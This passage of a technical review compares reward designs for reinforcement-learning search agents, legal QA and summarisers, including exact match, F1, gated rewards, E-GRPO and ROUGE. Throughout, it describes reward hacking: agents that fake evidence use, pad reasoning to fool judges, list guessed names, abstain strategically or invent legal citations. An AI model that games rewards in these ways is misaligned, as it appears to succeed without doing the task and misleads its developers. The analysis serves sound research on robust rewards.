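In the comparison by Song and colleagues, the agent trained on exact match got 36.3 per cent of answers exactly right, averaged over three sets of multi-hop questions, against 50.5 per cent with the containment reward and 53.0 per cent with F1. Most of the shortfall came from 2WikiMultiHopQA and a smaller test set called Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, the third set, the agent scored 55.0 by exact match, close to the F1 agent's 58.0. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions, but strict wording was not the whole problem. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent scored 29.0 by both exact match and the more lenient containment match, so it was giving wrong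 answers rather than correct ones worded differently.

The comparison used only one run per reward. It also confounded the kind of match with the reward's scale, because the exact-match and containment rewards ranged from −1 to 1 while F1 ranged from 0 to 1.

The containment reward did less harm than one might expect. The agent trained on it scored 59.5 by containment match, against 60.6 for the F1 agent. The format rules probably limited the harm, because they allowed only a short final answer between the answer tags, which left little room for lists, and subtracted 2 from the reward of any rollout that broke them.

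### When F1 does worse

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite ranking. They rebuilt Search-R1, a widely copied recipe that rewards only exact match, and also trained a version with F1 as the reward. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent trained on F1 got 39.1 per cent of answers exactly right across seven test sets, against 42.2 per cent for the agent trained on exact match. It also scored lower on F1 itself, at 47.1 against 49.6.

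Early in training, answers were about 18 per cent longer on average under F1, which is consistent with F1 slightly rewarding hedging. The serious problem came later, when the agent gave far fewer answers, though the accuracy of those it did give stayed fairly stable.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a missing answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so the agent avoids the effort of reasoning. That can't be the full explanation, because exact match treats missing and wrong answers alike too. If anything, F1 gives the agent more reason to answer, since a partly correct answer earns something. Neither reward charges for effort. What started the collapse remains unclear, but the repair is simple:

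$$R = F_1 - 0.1 \times [\text{no search}] - 0.1 \times [\text{no answer}]$$

Once the reward included a 0.1 penalty for skipping either step, the agent kept answering, and its exact-match score rose to 42.9 per cent. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 28.8 to 32.1 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent under the exact-match reward. The study did not test the exact-match reward with the same penalties, so some or all of the lead may come from the penalties rather than F1.

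An agent can also overuse tags when it gets no reward for them. The original Search-R1 prompt told the agent to reason inside tags every time it received new information. When Xu and colleagues trained with this prompt, the agent began to produce more and more reasoning tags, and training collapsed. Over the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags had a correlation of 0.43 with the reward, compared with about −0.05 in stable training. A shorter prompt that did not ask for reasoning avoided the collapse and raised exact match from 40.3 to 42.2 per cent on the 7B model. The correlation covers only ten steps and may be a coincidence, but a developer who rewards each reasoning block would be encouraging a pattern that can appear even without a reward.

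### A controlled comparison on a small model

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four hops. They compared three rewards, with three random seeds each, and kept everything else the same. The rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shared no word with the reference. The floor was not added to the F1 score, so an answer with an F1 of 0.5 still earned 0.5.

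The table gives the average exact-match score on seven test sets, using each run's best checkpoint within the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2 per cent. The last column is the share of rollouts on multi-hop questions that ran out of turns or gave no readable answer.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Unfinished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a 0.1 floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 5.0 |
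| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 12.7 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 22.8 |

Exact match came last with every seed, even though exact match was also the test. It came last on F1 and containment match too.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the exact-match reward varied too little within groups for GRPO to learn much. At the start of training, only about 4.6 per cent of rollouts matched the reference answer exactly. If every question were equally hard, about 79 per cent of groups of five rollouts would contain no match, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. F1 still gives rollouts different scores in many of those groups, because some wrong answers share a word with the reference. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not log how much rewards varied within groups. Larger groups might help as much as a different reward.

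The agents trained with exact match failed mostly because they didn't finish. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, these agents were right 38.6 per cent of the time, slightly more than the F1 agents (37.8 per cent) and the agents with the floor (34.1 per cent). But more than a fifth of the exact-match agents' rollouts never produced an answer. Unfinished rollouts and wrong answers both score 0 under exact match, whereas a finished answer can receive partial credit under F1. With the seed that ran longest, the F1 agent cut its tool calls from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, while the exact-match agent still made 6.2. Exact match was associated with shorter responses in the study by Song and colleagues but with longer rollouts here, so neither effect should be treated as a fixed property of the reward.

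The floor, a small format reward, reduced unfinished rollouts from 12.7 to 5.0 per cent without lowering average accuracy. But it also made the training curve misleading. With seed 44, the run with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training (20.5 per cent). A developer who chose a reward by comparing these training scores would have picked the one that rewarded well-formed wrong answers.

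With only three seeds, exact match would have about a 4 per cent chance of finishing last every time even if the reward made no difference. The chance that one of the three rewards would finish last every time is about 11 per cent. The study also chose its best checkpoints using the same test sets on which it reports results. In the longest run, exact match recovered to 31.8 per cent by step 310 and overtook the run with the floor, which suggests that it may be slow rather than simply worse.

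The next table collects the comparisons. All figures are exact-match percentages, and they can be compared only within a row because the test sets differ.

| Study and model | Exact-match reward | F1 reward | F1 with a floor or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 7B | 36.3 | – | 53.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, 7B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, 3B | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B | 27.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 |

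F1 with some protection against missing or malformed answers ranked first in all four rows, though by less than a point in two of them. In the first row, the exact-match run had the same format penalty. F1 alone caused the agent to stop answering in one study but not in another, and Jayadas and colleagues could not explain the difference. They rule out model size and the lack of a format term as sufficient explanations, since their own F1 agents had no floor and kept answering. The sensible starting point is F1 with a small floor or penalty, and a separate log of how often the agent answers.

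### Tool calls that do not affect the answer

An agent can search, ignore the results, answer from memory and still earn the full reward. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking, which they define as earning high reward through well-formed tool calls and correct answers when the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They apply the term only to retrieval. When an agent uses a calculator, the output is often the answer itself, so an error is visible. A retrieved passage only informs the answer, and an agent can guess while writing "the search results confirm".

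They describe two signs. One is that the agent settles on one tool or one kind of call whatever the question. The other is that its reasoning and answer stay the same when the retrieved text changes in a way that matters.

Their evidence for the first sign comes from DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained with format and answer rewards. They retrained it with a larger set of tools, including one that looks up facts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). After retraining, 94.6 per cent of its calls were web searches and only 3.2 per cent opened web pages. It was therefore working mostly from titles and snippets, although it was supposed to search first and then read the most promising pages.

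A narrow choice of tools is weak evidence of gaming on its own, because one tool may be the best for most questions. The retrained agent also remained fairly accurate, although the extra tool brought no benefit. Averaged over seven test sets, a model judge accepted 60.2 per cent of its answers, compared with 61.8 per cent for the version with fewer tools.

The second sign is closer to the definition. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" but kept the response's structure, DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it had searched for. They report seeing this consistently, but give only one example and no rate.

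#### Rewards for using the evidence

Proof-of-Use, the proposed remedy, gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating whether the results were helpful, yes or no, and citing the identifiers of the items it will use. Three rewards build on this format.

The citation reward is +1 for a step if the tags parse, the cited identifiers exist, and the verdict matches the citations ("yes" with at least one identifier, "no" with none). Otherwise it is −1. This is itself a format reward, so an agent could earn +1 at every step by declaring every result unhelpful and citing nothing, or by answering "yes" and citing an item at random.

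The evidence-sensitivity reward tests whether the verdict depends on the text. Let q be the agent's probability of answering "yes" after seeing the real results, and q′ its probability after the training program has altered them. If the agent said yes, the program replaces the cited items with text on another topic. If it said no, the program replaces one item with an invented passage that looks relevant. The reward is

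$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent said yes} \\ q' - q & \text{if the agent said no} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent cites an article about Lindqvist with q = 0.9. If a soup recipe replaces the article and q′ is 0.3, the agent earns q − q′ = 0.6. An agent that says "yes" to anything still has q′ = 0.9, so it earns 0. To save computation, the program tests only one step per rollout.

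This reward is harder to game than the citation reward, but it measures the agent's verdict and not its answer, so an agent could learn to judge relevance well and still answer from memory. When the agent has said no, the reward also favours a rise in confidence after an invented passage, even though the passage might be false. That is appropriate if "helpful" means relevant, but it doesn't teach the agent to doubt a source.

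The third reward connects the evidence to the answer. A model judge scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited items support it. The training program mixes this score with a judged score for correctness:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha \times \text{support} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{correctness}$$

The weight α starts high and falls as the agent gets more answers right, so the emphasis of training shifts from supported answers to correct ones. The total reward is the mean of the three rewards, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

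With α = 0.5 and an evidence-sensitivity reward of 0.6, a correct, supported answer after a search earns (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.87. A wrong answer that faithfully repeats a misleading source earns (1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.70. A correct answer from memory, with no search, earns (0 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.17. This ranking suits a component whose readers need to check sources, but is much less suitable for one that should answer easy questions quickly.

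#### Results and missing controls

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and compared it with DeepResearcher retrained on the same tools. Averaged over the seven test sets, Proof-of-Use had an F1 score of 57.2, compared with 52.6 for DeepResearcher, and the judge accepted 67.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 60.2 per cent. The F1 gap is the safer estimate of the improvement, because a model judge also supplied the correctness reward in training.

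The Proof-of-Use agent lost fewer points than DeepResearcher when a deliberately useless tool was added. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. On a second biomedical set, it lost 0.4 points and DeepResearcher lost 4.5. The Proof-of-Use agent also passed the test with the word "content", marking the result as unhelpful and trying another tool. This is less impressive because the evidence-sensitivity reward had trained it on almost the same test.

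The paper describes its ablations without giving final scores. Removing the support reward made training unstable, with frequent late collapses. A fixed average of support and correctness gave slower early progress and a lower final level than the changing weight. Testing evidence sensitivity at two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the result.

Before reinforcement learning, the Proof-of-Use model trained on worked examples from GPT-5. Those examples alone did not produce the gains, since the model trained only on them scored an F1 of 42.2 on HotpotQA, against 54.9 after the full training. But the study has no run that starts from the same examples and then uses ordinary format and answer rewards, so it is hard to say how much of the lead comes from the new rewards and how much from the examples.

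### Five summed rewards

Verma also tried to reward good searching directly. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained on correctness alone had stopped improving below the level of a published 3-billion-parameter one, so Verma added four more terms:

$$R = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

The grounding term measures how many of the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages. The cost term counts tool calls. The redundancy term penalizes near-identical queries, and the last term penalizes malformed calls. The reward function had to extract the information for these terms from the transcript, because the training software passed it only the agent's text and the reference answer.

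The agent improved at first, answering 26.8 per cent of held-out questions exactly right by step 500. By about step 1,000 the training score had risen to roughly 0.50 and grounding to about 88 per cent, but exact match had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs growing until they hit the length limit. It collapsed again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the limit, so a short limit is unlikely to be the cause. Verma blames the summed reward, in which each term adds to the total whether or not the answer is right.

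At step 1,000 the agent was making about one query per question, which doesn't seem to fit Verma's account that it learned to look busy, with many searches and grounded-looking answers. A single search incurs only a small penalty and can't be redundant, and an answer copied from any retrieved passage is fully grounded. If the agent searches once for the whistleblower and copies out "Ana Duarte", it earns every part of the reward except F1. A two-hop question usually needs a second search, which the summed reward penalizes.

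A separate run on F1 alone had the opposite problem. The agent made far more searches than it needed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Verma concludes that an agent will make needless calls unless the reward penalizes them. But Jayadas and colleagues' small agents roughly halved their tool calls under F1 with no such penalty. Those agents had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and a rollout that reached it earned nothing, so the limit may have acted as a penalty on extra calls.

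### The smooth gate

Verma's repair was to multiply the extra terms by a gate that depends on F1:

$$R = F_1 + g \times (\text{the other four terms}), \qquad g = F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.73 at x = 1. The answers scored earlier give these values:

| Answer | F1 | Gate | Share of the maximum gate |
|---|---|---|---|
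| Ana Duarte | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The list of five names | 0.33 | 0.19 | 27% |
| Paul Costa | 0.50 | 0.31 | 43% |
| Lindqvist | 0.67 | 0.44 | 60% |
| Paul Lindqvist | 1 | 0.73 | 100% |

A wrong answer that shares no word with the reference now earns nothing for good behaviour, which closes the loophole in the summed reward. But the gate measures word overlap rather than correctness, so naming Paul Costa, who had nothing to do with the affair, still opens it almost halfway. An agent can no longer gain reward by copying just any name it finds, but it can by copying one with a familiar first name or by listing several names.

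The practical benefit of a smooth gate over a hard one is that a nearly correct answer earns a little for being well grounded. Verma recommends the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but methods such as GRPO don't need this because they use only the reward's value, never its derivative. The logistic factor adds little because it varies only between 0.5 and 0.73, so multiplying by F1 alone would produce almost the same ranking. A developer worried about partial overlap could use exact match as the gate and keep F1 as the main reward.

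Like a hard gate, this one gives no guidance when F1 is close to zero on nearly every rollout. Verma advises training on worked examples first, giving more partial credit, or starting with easier questions. Song and colleagues took the opposite approach to the same problem. They rewarded searches before they rewarded answers, then removed the search reward once the agent had learned to search.

The evidence that the gate stopped the collapse is mixed. In a later ablation, Verma went back to the plain sum and training did not collapse, although the results were worse and declined over time. By then the recipe also included Clip-Cov, a method that keeps the agent's outputs from becoming too uniform, and without it training was erratic even with the gate. So the gate seems to improve an agent that other measures keep stable. A gate with constant weights did worst of all the variants that changed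 the reward's structure. The ablations of individual terms are incomplete. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost term at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy term had not started.

Some of the easiest gains came from changing the agent's setup rather than its reward. Raising the turn limit to four improved the multi-hop accuracy of Verma's agent by about 15 points, because the agent had been running out of turns before its last search. Jayadas and colleagues found that replacing a long system prompt with a short user message raised their untrained model's exact-match score 6.6-fold. If an agent searches once and then guesses, developers should check the turn limit and the prompt before concluding that the reward taught it to do so.

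The final scores are the least certain part of Verma's account. Two evaluations of the same gated agent, each with 500 questions per test set, give average exact-match scores of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Verma reports the conflict and lists possible causes, such as different test files or answer extraction, but doesn't choose between the figures. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000. That fall may still be real if both checkpoints went through the same evaluation, and a few points' difference wouldn't change the finding that the agent later collapsed. But the size of the gate's benefit is unknown until someone reconciles the two sets of results.

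## Rewarding the names and citations an output contains

Suppose a search agent works out that Paul Lindqvist exposed Ana Duarte's ministry, but gives the wrong university as its final answer. A reward based only on the final answer gives this attempt 0, the same as an attempt that never identified Lindqvist. Searching the agent's reasoning for "Paul Lindqvist" would distinguish the two attempts with almost no extra computation. Developers often already have the names to search for, because many training questions are written by programs that start with known facts and hide the names in them.

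### How E-GRPO rewards a near miss

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, turned this idea into a training method called Entity-aware Group Relative Policy Optimization (E-GRPO). They used two question generators. ASearcher starts with a simple question and repeatedly replaces a name with a description, such as "the auditor", or a vaguer term. SailorFog-QA samples a cluster of linked entities from a knowledge graph and has a language model write a question that obscures them. Developers usually keep only the finished question and its answer, but Zhao and colleagues also kept the hidden names.

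If a question has m hidden names, the match rate of rollout i is the share of them that appear in the agent's reasoning. The training program then divides this rate by the highest one in the group:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\text{hidden names mentioned}}{m} \qquad\qquad \hat{\gamma}_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_{\max}}$$

If no rollout mentions a hidden name, every normalised rate is 0. The reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \alpha\,\hat{\gamma}_i & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout has a format error or is too long} \end{cases}$$

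with α set to 0.3 in the main experiments. A correct answer earns 1 however few names the agent mentions. The normalisation puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, and it also removes the effect of a badly chosen name that no rollout could be expected to find.

Before training with this reward, Zhao and colleagues checked whether correct attempts matched more of the names than failed ones. An existing agent, WebSailor-7B, attempted each question eight times. Correct attempts had a higher average match rate than failed ones on 1,939 questions and a lower one on 487. Many failed attempts matched no names, but others matched a good share, and the method is meant to reward these near misses. The agent had no incentive to mention names, so the four-to-one ratio can't show that the relationship would hold after training with the reward.

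The training results are better evidence because the tests score only the final answer, so an agent can't improve its result by mentioning more names. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 questions, with searches over a local copy of Wikipedia. Average accuracy on seven question-answering sets was 60.2 per cent before reinforcement learning, 61.4 after ordinary GRPO and 64.2 after E-GRPO. When the trained agents searched the live web instead, the GRPO agent scored 66.2 and the E-GRPO agent 67.8.

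E-GRPO also led on four harder web-research benchmarks, with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. The 30B model's lead over GRPO was only 0.6 to 1.4 points, and on GAIA, a set of 103 questions, this was one extra correct answer.

### Four hidden names worked by hand

A longer version of the question is "Which university was attended by the auditor who brought down a finance minister, founded a watchdog and wrote a book about tax?" The hidden names are Ana Duarte, Paul Lindqvist, Fiscal Watch and *The Missing Billion*. The table shows a group of eight rollouts with α = 0.3.

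| What happens in the rollout | Names matched | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies all four and answers correctly | 4 | 1 | +2.53 |
| Identifies Duarte, Lindqvist and Fiscal Watch, then names the wrong university | 3 | 0.225 | +0.11 |
| Lists twenty people and organisations that might fit, including those three, and answers wrongly | 3 | 0.225 | +0.11 |
| Writes "It can't be Ana Duarte" and answers wrongly | 1 | 0.075 | −0.36 |
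| Mentions none of the four and answers wrongly (four rollouts) | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

E-GRPO is designed to encourage rollouts like the second. The third gets the same reward for a list of guesses, because the match rate measures recall and ignores the seventeen wrong names. As with containment match, adding a name never lowers the score. The fourth rollout mentions a correct name only to reject it, yet scores higher than the rollouts that match nothing.

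Normalising by the group's best match rate makes this problem worse on hard questions. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and the only hidden name in any rollout is the rejected Duarte, which appears in one. That rollout matches one name out of four, a rate of 0.25. Because this is also the group's maximum, the normalised rate is 1 and the rollout earns the full 0.3. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get in a group of eight. Lowering α would not help, because it cancels just as a small format weight does when no rollout is correct. Zhao and colleagues count the signal from all-wrong groups as a benefit of the method, which it is if the matched name reflects real progress.

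One of the paper's examples shows how a name can match without any such progress. The correct answer is the polar explorer Karl Weyprecht, and the hidden names are *Tegetthoff* (his ship), the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO identified the ship but wrongly answered Julius von Payer. It had planned to look for honours such as the Founder's Medal or the Patron's Medal, then settled on the Patron's Medal. E-GRPO would give this attempt credit for two of the three names, the ship and the Founder's Medal, even though the agent had dropped the Founder's Medal.

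### The defences and their limits

In preliminary experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent had mentioned each entity. The agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases that did not contain the right names, and the judge gave it partial credit. Exact string matching stopped this but misses spelling variants and abbreviations, so they later had a model write five to ten variants of each name in advance and matched those exactly. Scores on the four web-research benchmarks stayed the same or rose by up to 0.7 points.

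They also matched names only in the agent's reasoning, not in the text its tools returned. When they counted both, more failed attempts had high match rates, often because a search result contained a name that the agent had not used. This restriction is sensible, but an agent could get around it by copying every name from the results into its reasoning. The limits on length and tool calls make that harder, since an overlong rollout earns 0. But the update skips overlong rollouts to keep training stable, so it doesn't directly make them less likely.

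The third defence caps the reward for a wrong answer at α, so it never outranks a correct one. But a wrong answer can still score above the group's mean, as the list of guesses does in the table, and the update then makes that answer more likely.

Zhao and colleagues tested several values of α. Accuracy on the four benchmarks peaked at 0.3 and fell on most of them at 0.5. They attribute the drop to the bonus distracting the model from the answer. Because α cancels in groups with no correct answer, this comparison only tests its effect in groups with at least one correct answer. The cancellation may also explain why reducing α steadily from 0.3 to 0 over the first 60 of 80 training steps made little difference. Until α reached exactly 0, the all-wrong groups would have produced the same updates as at 0.3.

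No one has tested whether trained agents start listing guesses. Match rate and accuracy rose together during training, which is reassuring because a model that only listed more names would raise its match rate but not its accuracy. A more direct test would count all the names in the reasoning, right and wrong, before and after training. If the total grew much faster than the number of correct names, the agent would be guessing.

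### Rewarding supported facts

E-GRPO's results were less favourable when a rival group, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), retrained it as a baseline in *Chaining the Evidence*, using different questions and again a smaller and a larger model. It beat GRPO on GAIA and on xbench-DeepSearch, another web-research benchmark, but did worse on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, the 30B model scored 24.1 per cent after GRPO and 17.1 after E-GRPO. Doubling the context length at test time shrank the gap to about two points. The group had more reason to tune its own method than a baseline, but developers still shouldn't assume that E-GRPO's gains will carry over to a new dataset.

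Their own method splits each question into single facts, and a fact counts only if it passes three checks by a model judge. The final response must name the entities involved, the pages it cites must support the fact, and a chain of supported facts must connect it to the answer. The reward uses the share of facts that pass, again divided by the group's best:

$$R = \text{correct} \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times \text{normalised share of facts})$$

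This gate works like the one for format, so a wrong answer gets no reward for the facts it contains. With this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6 per cent on the four benchmarks, compared with 28.7 per cent after GRPO.

Removing the third check lowered the average to 31.9. Agents had learned to find entities that fitted one fact but were unrelated to the answer, such as another minister who resigned after an audit. Zhang and colleagues also read at most 20 cited pages per response, so an agent couldn't raise its score by citing everything it found.

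Extending the fact reward to wrong answers lowered the average to 27.1, below GRPO's. Zhang and colleagues explain that wrong rollouts then got positive advantages in groups with few correct ones. This is only indirect evidence against E-GRPO's central choice, because they tested a different reward.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the partial credit for wrong answers but gives it for facts instead of names. For example, one question about a concert tour comes with the claim that the Carpe Diem Tour ended in 2012. A model judge finds the first retrieved text that supports each claim, and the step that retrieved it gets the credit. Finding the same fact again earns no credit, and neither does guessing it, because the agent's own words don't count. The weakness is that an agent gets credit for text it retrieved and then ignored, which Zhao and colleagues avoided by matching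 only the reasoning.

Luo and colleagues normalise the credit for each step separately before multiplying it by a weight, so the weight doesn't cancel out. At the best weight, 0.5, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.9 per cent on GAIA, compared with about 35 per cent after GRPO. At a weight of 1.0, it scored 37.2 per cent. They did not compare the method with E-GRPO, so the results can't show whether facts make a better reward than names. A correct answer often needs only some of the listed facts. In a sample of rollouts, the median correct one had found 42 per cent of them, and the median failed one had found 26 per cent. A reward that required all of them would encourage unnecessary searches.

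### Matching names in the search results

Another option is to look for the names in what the search engine returns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, did this for a component that rewrites another agent's search queries. Each training example lists the entities that the agent should find at that step. A query hits an entity if at least three of its top ten results mention it, and a batch of queries hits the entity if any one of them does. The training program runs both the original and the rewritten queries and compares them:

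| Original queries hit the entity | Rewritten queries hit it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | +1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | +0.1 |
| Yes | No | −0.8 |
| No | No | −0.2 |

The reward is the average score over the expected entities. If the original queries found only Duarte, and the rewritten ones find Duarte, Lindqvist and Fiscal Watch but not the book, the reward is (0.1 + 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.2)/4 = 0.475. An output that doesn't parse or contains no queries gets −1. A batch with a negative score also gets −1 if at least half of its queries return no results.

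The component can't earn this reward just by mentioning a name, but it can earn it by putting the name in a query. A search for "Paul Lindqvist" will mostly return pages that mention Paul Lindqvist, whether or not the agent had any reason to suspect him. The prompt tells the component not to put suspected answers in its queries, but no term in the reward enforces this or penalizes extra queries. Guessing a different name in each of ten queries can therefore score as well as one well-chosen search.

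*YIELD* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents that interview people. It rewards the agent for each new entity in the other person's reply, but not for entities the agent mentioned first. Developers could apply the same rule to search queries, but it would also withhold credit from legitimate follow-up searches, such as when the agent has already found Lindqvist and needs to look up his education.

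QREF's results give little sign that the query writer came to rely on guessing. On BrowseComp, WebSailor-32B answered 10.8 per cent of questions correctly on its own. With QREF, which also filters the search results, it answered 15.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning of the query writer and 17.6 per cent after reinforcement learning. Across two agents and four benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. It also reduced the share of queries whose results the filter rejected entirely, whereas wild guesses would probably have increased it. Counting the queries that contain a name the agent hasn't yet found would test this properly.

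### Counting citations in legal answers

Citations invite the same shortcut, because a program can count them without opening any of them. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained a model on such a count, with no reward for being right. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

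$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

where c̃ measures citations, l̃ legal jargon and w̃ length in words. Each is the number of standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, limited to between −3 and 3.

| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
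| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy, counting missing answers as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy when the model gave an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |

The lost answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, since 0.109 × 0.657 is about 0.072. The apparent improvement in the last row is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, accuracy among the answered questions fell from 54.2 to 20.0 per cent, but the model gave only five answers after training. The model may have kept whatever legal ability it had, but there are too few answers to establish that.

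Sahoo and Shenk describe the behaviour as strategic abstention. The reward is the same whether or not a long essay reaches an answer. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the average score late in training is about 1.0, so a long essay with no answer beats a short correct reply. This explains why the model wrote essays, but not why it left out the answer, since adding "Answer: Yes" would, if anything, slightly raise the score by making the essay two words longer.

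The model may simply have run out of room to answer. The software stopped every output at 256 tokens, but the length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than could fit. Average length grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. Since the answer had to come last, the limit would cut it off. This explanation seems likelier because it doesn't require the model to have learned to avoid answering. Running the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. The reward caused the failure either way, but if the answers were cut off, asking for the answer first might recover many of them.

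The study is better evidence about rewarding length than about rewarding citations. Length had the smallest weight but changed the most relative to its normal variation. GRPO's normalisation probably contributed, because in a group where no rollout contains a citation or legal jargon, only length varies, and normalisation cancels its weight. In one example from Sahoo and Shenk, the model answered a question correctly in two words before training. After training, it wrote 203 words with no citations, no legal jargon and no answer.

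The citations that did appear show why citations should be checked as well as counted. In 84 outputs from the trained model, a program found 12 case names, all of which passed a plausibility test that required only three characters in each party's name. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles a real case, *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But the program kept only one word per party, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real *International Shoe v. Washington*, and the audit doesn't show how many of the cases were invented. Sahoo and Shenk suggest counting only citations that appear in a case-law database. That would remove the reward for invented cases, but a real case can still be irrelevant to the question, just as an agent trained with Proof-of-Use's citation reward could cite a retrieved item at random.

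## Rewarding summaries for overlap, length and coverage

Developers who train summarisers often score each output against a human-written summary. They usually use ROUGE, a family of overlap scores that was built to compare summarisation systems and that researchers later used as rewards. ROUGE-1 counts the individual words that the two texts share, so its F1 is essentially the token F1 defined earlier. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

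Suppose the reference is "Acme bought Brill" and the output is "Brill bought Acme". All three words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1. ROUGE-2 is 0 because the output contains neither of the reference's word pairs, "Acme bought" and "bought Brill". The longest shared sequence is one word, so precision and recall are both 1/3 and ROUGE-L is 0.33. A checker that looks for the two company names gives the output a full score.

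ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L depend on word order, not on who bought whom, so they only seem to detect the reversal here. The table also includes a true sentence in the passive voice and a longer version of the false sentence.

| Reference | Output | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme bought Brill | Brill bought Acme | No | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Acme bought Brill | Brill was bought by Acme | Yes | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
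| Acme bought Brill in a deal worth two billion dollars on Friday | Brill bought Acme in a deal worth two billion dollars on Friday | No | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The true sentence never scores higher than the false one when both are scored against the same reference. In the longer sentence, the nine words after the company names match the reference exactly, so the error has little effect on the score.

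### Training on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in three ways. One version learned to predict the words of the reference summaries (likelihood training). Another continued from there with ROUGE-L as its only reward. GRPO did not exist yet, so the training method compared each sampled summary with the model's own most likely one and made the sample more probable if it scored higher. The third version mixed the two objectives:

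$$L = \gamma\, L_{\text{ROUGE}} + (1 - \gamma)\, L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

They set γ to 0.9984. Because γ also has to correct for the very different magnitudes of the two losses, this value doesn't necessarily mean that likelihood has little influence.

People then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
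|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Paulus and colleagues found that training on ROUGE alone gave the best ROUGE scores but the worst summaries. Their most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. When the team used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

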